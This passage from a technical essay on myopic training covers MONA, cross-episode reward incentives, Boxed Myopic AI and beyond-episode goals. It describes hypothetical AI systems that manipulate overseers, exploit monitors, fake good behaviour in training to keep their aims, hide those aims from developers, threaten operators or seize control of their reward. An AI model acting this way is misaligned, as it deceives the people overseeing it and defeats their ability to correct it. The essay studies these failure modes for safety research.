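where s′ is the next state and the last term is the highest approval available there. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the best actions in a three-step task earn approvals of 8.1, 9 and 10. The equivalent rewards are 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and finally 10. An agent trained on immediate approval and one trained on these delayed rewards have the same best policy. An overseer who perfectly forecasts a faulty reward therefore teaches the same hacks as the faulty reward itself.

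Ngo expects this to matter most when the agent can manipulate its overseer. In one of his examples, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue, finds the propaganda persuasive and approves. An overseer who can't imagine the later paragraphs in detail is safe from this, but may also be unable to judge useful plans that depend on details. For example, if an agent makes a particular bolt for a rocket months before assembly, the overseer has to know that the rocket will need that bolt to judge the agent's work.

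### Shah's answer

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that perfect approval would be no safer than the equivalent perfect reward. But he defended myopic training on the grounds that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, while a small error in approval is unlikely to do so.

Suppose a reward function mistakenly gives 0.1 per step in a state where the agent can stay forever. With γ = 0.99, staying there is worth 10, so the agent prefers it to an intended task worth 5. Ordinary training adds up rewards from later steps, so it can multiply a repeated error by up to 1/(1−γ), here 100. MONA doesn't add up later rewards, so if an overseer's approval for entering that state is 0.1 too high, the agent's comparison at that step is off by only 0.1.

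Shah's own example was a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person who judged each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo replied that a person who noticed the circling could just as well have lowered the reward. He also doubted that an overseer could train a capable agent without estimating long-term consequences. If the overseer estimates them from the same mistaken reward, the approval in the arithmetic example is wrong by 10 instead of 0.1, and the advantage disappears.

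Shah and Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thinks they can, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and work out consequences only in unfamiliar situations. He also expects AI systems to help overseers, for instance through debates in which two models criticise each other's proposals, making the overseers more capable than the agent. Ngo expects agents to be most valuable when they find new strategies, for which people have no habits or rules.

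The MONA experiments give some support to both Ngo and Shah. Agents on the grid tolerated a lot of random error in approval, which fits Shah's view, although Lindner describes random noise as fairly harmless and worries more about consistent bias. Hacking returned with a frozen model, which fits Ngo's view that forecasts of a faulty reward inherit its faults. But none of these experiments used human overseers or an agent more capable than its overseer, which is the case Ngo and Shah disagree about most.

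In his interview with Filan, Lindner responded to the example of the novel by granting that a manipulative policy could earn the most approval. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because training proceeds by small improvements and the first steps towards manipulation would usually look odd or useless. Filan then described a hypothetical agent that makes chemicals, one of which happens to make its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees approving of the result and so approves now, and training pushes the agent towards stronger versions of the chemical. Lindner did not object to the logic, but doubted that real tasks would often work that way.

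### Approval from a learned model

Human approval for every step of a long task would be expensive, so developers would probably train a model to provide it. This creates a new opportunity for reward hacking. Yang and colleagues observe that accurate rewards for individual steps require expert knowledge and careful labelling, and that a policy may learn to exploit any component designers add to a reward.

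Heath tried learned approval in the camera task. One simple model predicted the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment. With up to 50 steps per episode, that could be as few as 31 episodes. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce competent behaviour or bring back the hack.

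An overseer's occasional mistakes may matter less if later steps can correct them. One reply under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve clicking the menu link, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The reply also suggests showing the overseer the page that loads right after each click, which would prevent many simple errors without revealing the final outcome.

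### Choosing between MONA and monitoring

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, because they expected to be able to detect and correct most hacks before these caused serious harm. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call tools without using the results, exploit fixed checking programs and deceive evaluators over several steps. It lists MONA and checks on individual tool calls among the possible remedies. In the test-writing experiment, however, the model received ratings for each step and still learned to hack under ordinary training.

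*Steering RL Training*, a set of experiments on coding tasks, compares several ways to reduce reward hacking without shortening the horizon. Some used a monitor to flag answers. Penalising the flagged answers reduced hacking more than removing them from training, but did more damage to coding performance when the monitor was inaccurate. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to hack without permission. This gave modest and unreliable protection.

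Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. They suggest considering MONA earlier for any safety property where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor can't catch them all. A team in that position can train one small model with MONA and another with ordinary training, using the same ratings, and compare them on a trusted evaluation that neither method uses for training. If ordinary training produces a higher measured reward but a lower score on that evaluation, as it did in the test-writing task, this would suggest that the model is learning to hack because of the long horizon.

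## Testing whether training rewards effects on later episodes

A short horizon, like the single step that MONA uses, keeps distant rewards from affecting training only if they can't affect it some other way. Calling a stretch of interaction an episode doesn't ensure this. For example, an agent may leave behind files that the next episode uses, or a developer may train several models and keep the one that did best over a hundred episodes. Training can then favour a model that gives up reward in one episode to gain more in a later one, even though the code counts only the rewards within each episode when it calculates the return.

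In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that seems natural to the designer, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training actively penalises a model for failing to pursue good results. The two often match because designers tend to end an episode where the environment resets, but a designer can't assume they do.

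Carlsmith's example of a badly chosen unit is a single prediction in the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict the next token of existing text. The network's calculations at one token also feed into its predictions of later tokens, so training adjusts those calculations to help with the later predictions too. Treating each prediction as an episode would wrongly suggest that training does not shape the model to prepare for later tokens.

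### An objection to the definition

A commenter on Carlsmith's text called the incentivised episode a confused concept, arguing that its definition specifies which events cause the updates but not what the updates encourage. If engineers could read a network's internal activity well enough to recognise concern for the distant future, and rewarded that activity, all the reward would arrive within the episode, but training would directly push the model to care about what happens afterwards. The commenter proposed the name "incentivizing episode", because the period is a cause of the updates and doesn't limit their effects.

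Carlsmith discusses a milder case, in which a company rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profits. The policy with the highest reward could be one that really aims at those profits. He grants that it is natural to say that training pushes the model towards this aim, but he still counts the aim as going beyond the episode because the updates depend on an overseer's forecast of the profits, not on the profits themselves.

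Drawing the line this way lets an engineer trace which events affect an update without knowing the model's aims. But the reader is right that the name "incentivised episode" can mislead. If the incentivised episode lasts ten minutes, training could still favour aims that extend beyond those ten minutes. The reader accepted that correcting this mistake might change little if such cases are rare.

### The two-day dilemma

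Carlsmith uses a dilemma to show how an agent might trade reward between episodes. Each day, an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or leaves a reward of 10 for the next day's agent. The designer treats each day as one episode. If every day's agent uses the same policy, always leaving the 10 earns 10 a day from the second day on, compared with 1 a day for always taking the 1.

The simple update from the first section, known as a policy gradient method, learns to take the 1. Suppose the agent currently makes each choice half the time. The usual reward, which the method subtracts from each day's reward, is then 5.5, and four kinds of day are equally likely:

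| Yesterday's choice | Today's choice | Today's reward | Push on today's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the 10 | Leaves 10 | 10 | +4.5 |
| Left the 10 | Takes 1 | 11 | +5.5 |
| Took the 1 | Leaves 10 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Took the 1 | Takes 1 | 1 | −4.5 |

The average push is −0.5 for leaving the 10 and +0.5 for taking the 1. A 10 left yesterday raises today's reward by 10 whatever the agent does today, so it doesn't favour leaving over taking. The agent gradually learns to take the 1 every time, and its reward falls to 1 a day. If the designer made each episode two days long, without a discount, leaving the 10 on the first day would get credit for 10 and taking the 1 would get credit for 1, so training would favour leaving the 10.

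Carlsmith was unsure whether receiving a gift, which gives the agent more reward than it expected, might strengthen the generous policy that produced the gift. The table shows that it doesn't. The unexpected reward strengthens whatever the agent does that day, which is just as likely to be taking the 1 as giving. These effects cancel because the policy chooses at random each day, independently of the previous day's choice. If the choices aren't independent, the agent can learn to cooperate.

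The table also shows that Carlsmith's two tests for the length of the incentivised episode can give different answers. Yesterday's choice changes today's push by 10 points, so the updates are causally sensitive to an action's effects a day later, and by that test the episode lasts more than a day. But training never penalises the agent for ignoring those effects, so by the other test it lasts one day. Tracing the data can therefore show where pressure might cross a boundary, but a calculation or an experiment is needed to show whether it does. Carlsmith acknowledges that a precise definition is difficult and recommends experiments as well as inspection.

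Redwood Research (2026) makes a similar argument about models that seek reward. A model that cooperated with its copies in other episodes would sometimes give up reward in the current one, and training would remove that behaviour. The argument is convincing if each update uses only the current episode's reward and no other process selects between models.

### Krueger's test

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several simple learners on a version of this dilemma. The title refers to learners that change the data they will receive later, as when a news recommender changes its readers' tastes. In the test, an agent repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

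| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per step, and always cooperating earns 0. The discount factor is 0 and the agent can't see its previous choice. A learner passes the test if it defects, because a learner that ignores future rewards should have no reason to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues wanted this outcome because an agent that never invests in the future has no incentive to change its users or surroundings for later gain.

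The basic policy gradient method almost always passed. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed. With a discount factor of 0, each estimate was the average reward that had followed the action so far. The agent picked the action with the higher average 90 per cent of the time and chose at random otherwise.

These averages mix rewards from different periods of training. The agent usually earns 0 for cooperating while it is mostly cooperating, and −0.5 for defecting while it is mostly defecting. The averages can therefore make cooperation look as good as defection, although defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating would after the same previous choice. An occasional defection after cooperating earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting. But if the agent switches to defecting, its rewards fall and lower that average again, so it returns to cooperating.

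Ten of 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed no sign that cooperation would fade. These agents' averages for both actions settled at about −0.07. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns (p − 1)/2 per step on average, so this figure corresponds to cooperating about 86 per cent of the time. The result depended on an artificial start, in which Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous choice to cooperation. Without this, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning will often produce anything else.

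### Selection among learners

Population-based training produced cooperation more readily. This method trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the test, each learner still used a policy gradient with a discount factor of 0, and selection depended on its reward at the last step before the comparison.

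Each learner's updates favour defection, because defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but selection between learners favours those that cooperate more, because their average reward of (p − 1)/2 rises with p. Cooperation became more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection lets its copies spread before the updates make them defect.

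Comparing learners after every step could still produce cooperation, even though each learner's score then covered only one step. This is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, and so benefits from its own past choice. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection, earns 0.5 and replaces another learner with a copy of itself. The copy also earns 0.5 on the next step, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. Soon, both defectors are learners that had also defected on the previous step, so they earn −0.5, less than the cooperators, and selection starts to remove them.

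To separate this effect from the effect of a longer horizon, the researchers replaced the selection step with a second policy gradient, which maximised the total reward over several steps. Cooperation then appeared only if the total covered more than one step. Optimising over a longer period is therefore enough to produce cooperation without copying between learners.

Krueger and colleagues found the same effect outside reinforcement learning. A learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so predicting 0 for each gave the smallest average squared error at that step. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stopped varying at the next step. This added more than 0.25 to the average squared error at the current step but reduced the error later. Learners hardly ever did this after ordinary training, but often did after population-based training.

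### A recommender and a remedy that only sometimes works

The same researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. In some runs, population-based training compared 20 of these networks every ten steps and copied those with the highest accuracy.

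Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests move faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, usually ending with a single type after a few hundred steps. Carroll and colleagues' recommender, described earlier, changed people's tastes because its objective measured their engagement over time. Here the objective measured only the accuracy of current predictions, and the additional pressure came from selection. The extra changes appeared only among networks with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so a weak model may pass a test that a stronger one would fail. The simulation was crude, and users would have changed even without selection, so it shows how selection can add to such changes, but not how large they would be on a real site.

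Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to a competitor. In the dilemma and the prediction task, this reduced investment in the future to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent when ten learners were compared after every step. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time, because an agent's reward no longer depended on its own previous choice.

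Swapping didn't reduce the changes in users on the simulated news site. The copies of the site developed different audiences, so a network that had adapted to one was poorly suited to the next. Without selection, swapping mainly made learning worse. Swapping also can only work if the benefit goes to a competing model. If every environment runs a copy of the same model, and developers later judge that model by its total performance, the model still benefits when its copies are swapped.

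### Language agents that learn across attempts

Later work on language models shows what happens when designers reward effects across episodes on purpose. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a system to learn from experience, usually by giving it several attempts at the same task and crediting early attempts for later success. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong, then began again from the same starting position. The return for an action at step t of attempt n was

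$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where g is the ordinary return within an attempt, N is the number of attempts (counted from 0) and γ_traj is a discount factor for each attempt of delay. Setting γ_traj to 0 gives ordinary training on single attempts. The main experiments used 0.6. Training also rewarded the note according to the result of the next attempt.

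The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, on two puzzle games and a simulated online shop, and compared it with the same model trained on single attempts. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update.

| Task | Single-attempt training: solved on first attempt (%) | Single-attempt training: solved within three (%) | Training across attempts: solved on first attempt (%) | Training across attempts: solved within three (%) |
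|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse at first but much better by the third attempt. If success gives a reward of 1 and the discount within each attempt is ignored, its return on MineSweeper is 0.60 at γ_traj = 0.6, compared with 0.54 for the other model. Its later gains outweigh its weaker first attempts whenever γ_traj is above about 0.36. This is the same trade-off as in the two-day dilemma, though it's unclear from the scores how much of the early loss came from deliberate exploration. On Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, there was no early loss. Jiang and colleagues also found that a higher γ_traj wasn't always better: 0.6 worked well on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 on MineSweeper.

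A designer can also reward improvement. In *MAGE* (2026), the reward for each attempt is its score minus the score of the previous attempt, and earlier actions get discounted credit for later improvements. If an agent scores 5 and then 10, its rewards are 5 and 5, which add up to 10. If it deliberately scores 0 first and then 10, its rewards are 0 and 10, which also add up to 10, so without a discount, wasting the first attempt does not reduce the total. With a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, the total is 8 if the agent tries on the first attempt and 6 if it wastes it.

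Credit can also pass between tasks. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained an agent on pairs of similar errands in AppWorld. The agent could save short programs during the first errand and use them in the second. If it completed both errands and reused a saved program, each errand earned an extra reward of 1. Test scenarios had three errands each, and the trained agent completed all three in 60.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 51.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO training without saved programs. It also generated less than half as much text. The agent had first learned from expert examples, so the extra reward may not account for all of the gain.

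These experiments show that language models can learn to prepare for later episodes when training gives credit for it. They don't measure how often this happens by accident. The same kind of credit could also reinforce harmful preparation. For example, if an agent saved a program that deceived the checker, and the program worked on the next errand, the extra reward would strengthen the habit of saving such programs.

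### How pressure crosses the boundary

Training that rewards effects on later episodes is easiest to notice in meta-reinforcement learning, because the formula for the return includes rewards from later episodes. Bootstrapping at a time limit can have a similar effect if the training data let one episode run into the next, because the value estimate can then include rewards from the next episode.

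Selection is harder to notice because it often happens outside the training code. Carlsmith describes 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the developers keep the one that does best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed early games to improve its last one would have an advantage, even if each update used reward from only one game. He expects this selection to be much weaker than the updates. A single choice among 1,000 agents conveys at most about 10 bits of information. But repeated choices add up, and the learners in Krueger's tests faced selection very often. Carlsmith also mentions researchers who try many algorithms and keep the best, but he considers this pressure too weak to matter much.

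Files, saved notes, databases and users' habits can survive a reset. A reply can also have a lasting effect on a reward model if developers later retrain the reward model on people's reactions to that reply. State that survives a reset lets the agent affect later episodes, but, as the two-day table shows, it isn't enough to make a simple policy gradient favour investment. For that, some other part of the training has to credit earlier actions for their later effects.

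When several copies of a model work together, shared rewards can give each copy credit for its effects on the others' episodes. Suppose five copies each write one part of a program, and the designer treats each part as a separate episode. One copy could tidy up the shared code, which would lower its own chance of success by 5 percentage points but raise each of the other four copies' chances by 3. If each copy's reward depends only on its own part, training discourages the tidying. Training encourages it if all five share the average reward, because tidying raises the average chance of success by 1.4 percentage points. The designer may want this, but the incentivised episode then includes the work of all five copies.

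### An audit

An engineer can look for these routes in the following order:

1. Pick one action and list every number that affects its update, including later rewards, value estimates and the group average. For each number, find the latest event on which it depends. Any event after the supposed end of the episode needs an explanation.
2. List everything that survives a reset. Write a harmless marker into each file store, cache or memory during one episode, and check whether the next episode can read it.
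3. List every point at which a person or program chooses between models, including the choice of which saved version to release. Record the score used, the number of episodes it covers, the number of candidates and how often the choice occurs.
4. Add a version of the two-day dilemma to a copy of the training environment, with the same update rule and the same selection steps. Measure whether training makes the agent more likely to give up reward for the next episode.
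5. If it does, remove one route at a time, for example by erasing saved files or turning off selection, and repeat the test.

The dilemma needs two comparisons. In the first, the agent can still give up the 1, but nobody receives the 10. A language model may be generous simply because it learned from human writing, and this comparison shows how much of its generosity is unrelated to later reward. In the second, both days belong to the same episode, so training should teach the agent to leave the 10. If it doesn't, a failure to cooperate in the main test is little evidence that training doesn't reward effects on later episodes, since the agent may be too weak or may have trained too briefly. Krueger and colleagues used very simple tests for this reason.

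The test also needs several training runs. If a third of runs lead to cooperation, as with Q-learning, an engineer who tries five has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no cooperation. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The model tested should be as capable as the one the developer intends to train, because on the simulated news site only the more accurate networks showed the effect.

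### Boxed Myopic AI

A designer can also try to enforce the episode boundary physically. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical system called Boxed Myopic AI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0 reward. If the operator stays, the episode ends at a time limit.

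The system chooses actions only to maximise the total reward of the current episode. While the door is closed, nothing it does can affect the outside world. By the time the operator leaves, the rewards for that episode are already fixed. Gaining money or influence outside therefore can't increase the episode's reward, however capable the system is.

The room doesn't prevent one episode from affecting the next, since the operator can leave, act on what the system wrote and return. The system ignores those later effects because it plans for one episode at a time. The method also needs the room, because a system that plans for one episode could otherwise use the internet to seize control of its reward before the episode ended.

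### What the theorem assumes and proves

The system has to learn how its rewards arise, and it might learn the wrong explanation. For example, it might model its reward as the number the computer's memory finally holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this explanation fits past experience as well as the correct one.

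Cohen and colleagues address this by having the system favour world-models that need little memory. World-models are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards, and the system considers a large set of them. Before seeing any data, it gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra memory cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have. Memory used between episodes is not penalised, so a model can compute what happened in the outside world after the door opens. At the start of each episode, the system picks the most probable model given its experience and plans with it.

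A model is benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the system's actions in that episode could cause. The safety theorem says that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode onwards, the chosen model is always benign}\right] = 1$$

A designer who wants a 99.9 per cent chance that the system will eventually use only benign models can get it by choosing a small enough β. The proof first shows that a small β eventually rules out models that use more memory than a perfectly accurate one. It then relies on an assumption that every highly accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than that, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room.

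The theorem also assumes that the correct world-model is among those the system considers, and that nobody tampers with the computer. A separate result shows that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. The system asks for the mentor's help more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it asks falls towards zero.

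There is little evidence for the assumption about memory. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) compared ten simulated control tasks and found that successful neural networks tended to be larger when the task had more variables. But the networks for two tasks with 24 variables had widths of 400 and 1,600, so network size must also depend on other differences between tasks. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues say they found no such data.

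### Practical objections

The theorem doesn't establish when the system becomes safe or how small β must be. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the system to learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Nobody could build the system as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of explanations. Its designers present it as a theoretical model whose features might be useful in practical systems. The room would also severely restrict the agent. An agent that edits a company's code or searches the web affects the outside world before its episode ends, so it loses the room's protection.

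Even in the room, the system has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception tolerable because people can discover the mistake and try again. They also suggest having two systems argue opposite sides in front of the operator. But a person may act on a false answer after leaving, and some mistakes are hard to undo. The system could also threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the system can act outside only through the operator. This works only if the operator recognises the danger and isn't unknowingly carrying out part of the plan.

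The rule about the door also gives the system an incentive to keep the operator inside until the time limit, because opening the door early reduces all remaining rewards to 0. A walking robot with a survival bonus has a similar incentive to prolong its episode. A short time limit reduces the system's incentive but leaves less time for useful work.

The theorem covers a system that chooses its actions by explicitly planning for one episode. A neural network trained by trial and error in the same room might not plan this way. If its developers tried several versions and kept the one whose advice worked best after the operators had left, they would be selecting for effects outside the room, and the locked door would not prevent this.

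## Judging whether the trained model cares only about the episode

If an engineer audits a training run and finds no way for anything after the end of an episode to affect the updates, the engineer can claim that training rewards only the episode. It takes separate evidence to show that the trained model behaves as if it cares only about the episode, which a tester can check by watching it. The claim that the model has no aims beyond the episode also needs its own evidence, since it is about motives, and such aims may not affect anything the model does in training.

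Training a model to maximise reward within an episode doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the episode, as an example adapted from Carlsmith shows. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the number of gold coins it collects during a ten-minute episode. Training might produce a model that wants coins within the ten minutes, or one that wants coins for all time. If nothing the agent does in training can affect the supply of coins afterwards, both models do best by collecting as many as they can straight away. They then earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the other.

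A model that wants coins within ten minutes and one that wants coins for all time behave differently only when they face a choice between the two aims. Suppose that after training, the agent can either collect 20 coins in ten minutes or spend those ten minutes building a machine that then makes one coin a minute. The first model collects the 20 coins, while the second builds the machine, which yields more in total after half an hour. If the same choice had come up in training, building the machine would have earned 0 and the updates would have discouraged it.

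A model's aim can be limited to the episode even if it isn't defined in terms of episodes or minutes. For example, a model might want each reply to be honest and not care what the reply leads to.

### Two sources of beyond-episode goals

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the incentivised episode. Carlsmith sorts these goals by how they relate to training-gaming, in which a model works out which behaviour is rewarded in training and deliberately produces it. Here, the model does so as a means to some further aim.

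In the more common story, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to training-gaming. The coin collector comes to want coins for all time because that aim earned as much reward as the narrower one. Later it acquires situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and that training can change its aims. It may then conclude that it will get the most coins in the long run by earning high reward now and collecting freely after training. The goal can also arise after the model understands its situation. A model being trained to do science might develop a general wish to understand the universe, and only later see that cooperating with training serves that wish.

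In the other story, the goal arises because it leads to training-gaming. Carlsmith imagines a science model that wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode. This sometimes distracts the model from the work that earns reward, so training will tend to change the goal. Training could make the model care about the work itself. It could also extend the model's curiosity to the indefinite future, because a model with that aim has a reason to earn high reward now and survive training unchanged.

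Training may be unable to make this second change, because it alters a network in small steps and each step has to raise the reward. If a small step extends the model's curiosity from ten minutes ahead to twenty, the model still has no reason to game training if it can't escape modification within those twenty minutes. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and says no tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out the change, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can achieve in very complex systems. For example, some people mistakenly believe that eyes couldn't have evolved.

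The distinction affects how likely a dangerous goal is. If goals arise independently of training-gaming, only some of them will happen to motivate it. But if updates select goals for their effect on reward, they will favour goals that motivate training-gaming, even if such goals would rarely arise by chance.

### Are short-sighted aims the default?

Training never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model whenever caring about this lowers its reward. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it spends them writing a letter that urges humanity to solve the problem this century, it gets no reward, and the updates make such letters less likely. Developers can add to this pressure by offering a coin-collecting model more coins after the episode if it gives up some now, and penalising it if it accepts.

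Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method for models that don't yet understand that they are in training. A model that does understand may refuse the trade, because accepting would reveal its aim and lead developers to change it. If it refuses, the training updates have no behaviour to correct.

On the other hand, goals have no time limit by default. "Solve the problem" is a simple aim, and a model that has it may still want the problem solved after its five minutes are up. If the model does learn a limit, the limit may not be in calendar time. An assistant trained with a budget of 100 clicks per task may learn to finish within 100 clicks. Those clicks might take two minutes in training, but they could take weeks if the assistant waits for people to answer between them. Carlsmith thinks the lack of a default time limit makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

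Some writers also expect capable models to reflect on their mixed habits and impulses and settle on a single long-term aim, as some people do after studying moral philosophy. Carlsmith gives this argument less weight because many capable people never reflect in this way, and many who do still focus on the near future.

### Turner's argument about reward

The case for short-sighted models is stronger if training produces models whose goal is reward itself, because the reward stops when the episode ends. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training with policy gradients usually won't produce such models. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the reward, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish,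 bins and how to grip things, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it, because training has never strengthened any computations about the button. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to stop putting rubbish away.

Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce models that aim for it, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't mainly want as many descendants as possible.

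Engineers use the episode boundary to calculate reward, but a robot whose aim is clean floors may have no information about it. This removes one reason to expect the model's aims to be limited to the episode, though it doesn't favour long-term aims over short ones.

Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed language models that are trained on text before reinforcement learning. That text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* also includes an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. This is clearly true of a system that searches explicitly for the actions with the highest predicted reward, such as Boxed Myopic AI, and Turner accepts it for AIXI, another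 theoretical agent of that kind.

### Longer episodes

Training on month-long episodes doesn't directly push a model to care about the distant future any more than training on five-minute ones does. As Carlsmith points out, no training process on Earth can penalise a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in five trillion years. He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat likelier, because a model that practises month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. He also suspects that a model with a one-year horizon would come to care about the indefinite future more easily than one with a five-minute horizon, but says he doesn't know how to justify this.

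A longer episode can make a model more dangerous even if the model's aims don't extend beyond the episode. If the model seeks reward and the episode lasts a month, it has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within that month.

Some developers will want their models to have long-term aims. If a company rewards actions for the profits they seem likely to bring, as in Carlsmith's earlier case, and this works as hoped, the company has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal. But the model may only learn to impress the evaluator. Carlsmith adds that forecasts distinguish between aims less sharply than results do. An evaluator may foresee that a plan will make the company successful in three years without seeing that it will also harm other people. The rewards then won't distinguish a model that would avoid the harm from one that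 wouldn't.

### A button that costs the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) proposes a test for a reward-seeking agent. In each episode, the agent can press a button that adds 1 to its reward in that episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that always presses gets −9 in every episode after the first, and one that never presses gets 0. An agent that cares only about the current episode should apparently press, since the penalty comes in the next episode.

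However, even a short-sighted agent may have a reason to refrain. It may assume that its copy in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, the previous copy probably pressed too, and the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the previous copy probably refrained, and the agent gets 0. An agent that reasons this way, which is called superrationality, would refrain only to get more reward in the current episode.

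Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. In a variant, the button takes 10 points from every copy after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to being past that step expects 1 − 10p points from pressing the button, so it won't press it if p is above 10 per cent.

| What the agent wants | What it believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | Its copies choose independently | Presses |
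| Reward in this episode | Its copies choose as it does | Refrains |
| Reward in this episode | It may be one of the copies that pay | Refrains |
| Reward in all episodes | Developers won't react to its choice | Refrains |
| Reward in all episodes | Developers will retrain it if it refrains | Presses |
| Not to press the button | Anything | Refrains |

A short-sighted agent and one that wants reward in all episodes might each press or refrain, but a tester can narrow down the explanations by changing the set-up. If the tester can convince the agent that this is the first episode, the agent will believe that no earlier copy could have helped or harmed it. A short-sighted agent then has much less reason to refrain, while an agent that wants reward in all episodes has as much reason as before. This test doesn't detect an agent that presses to look short-sighted.

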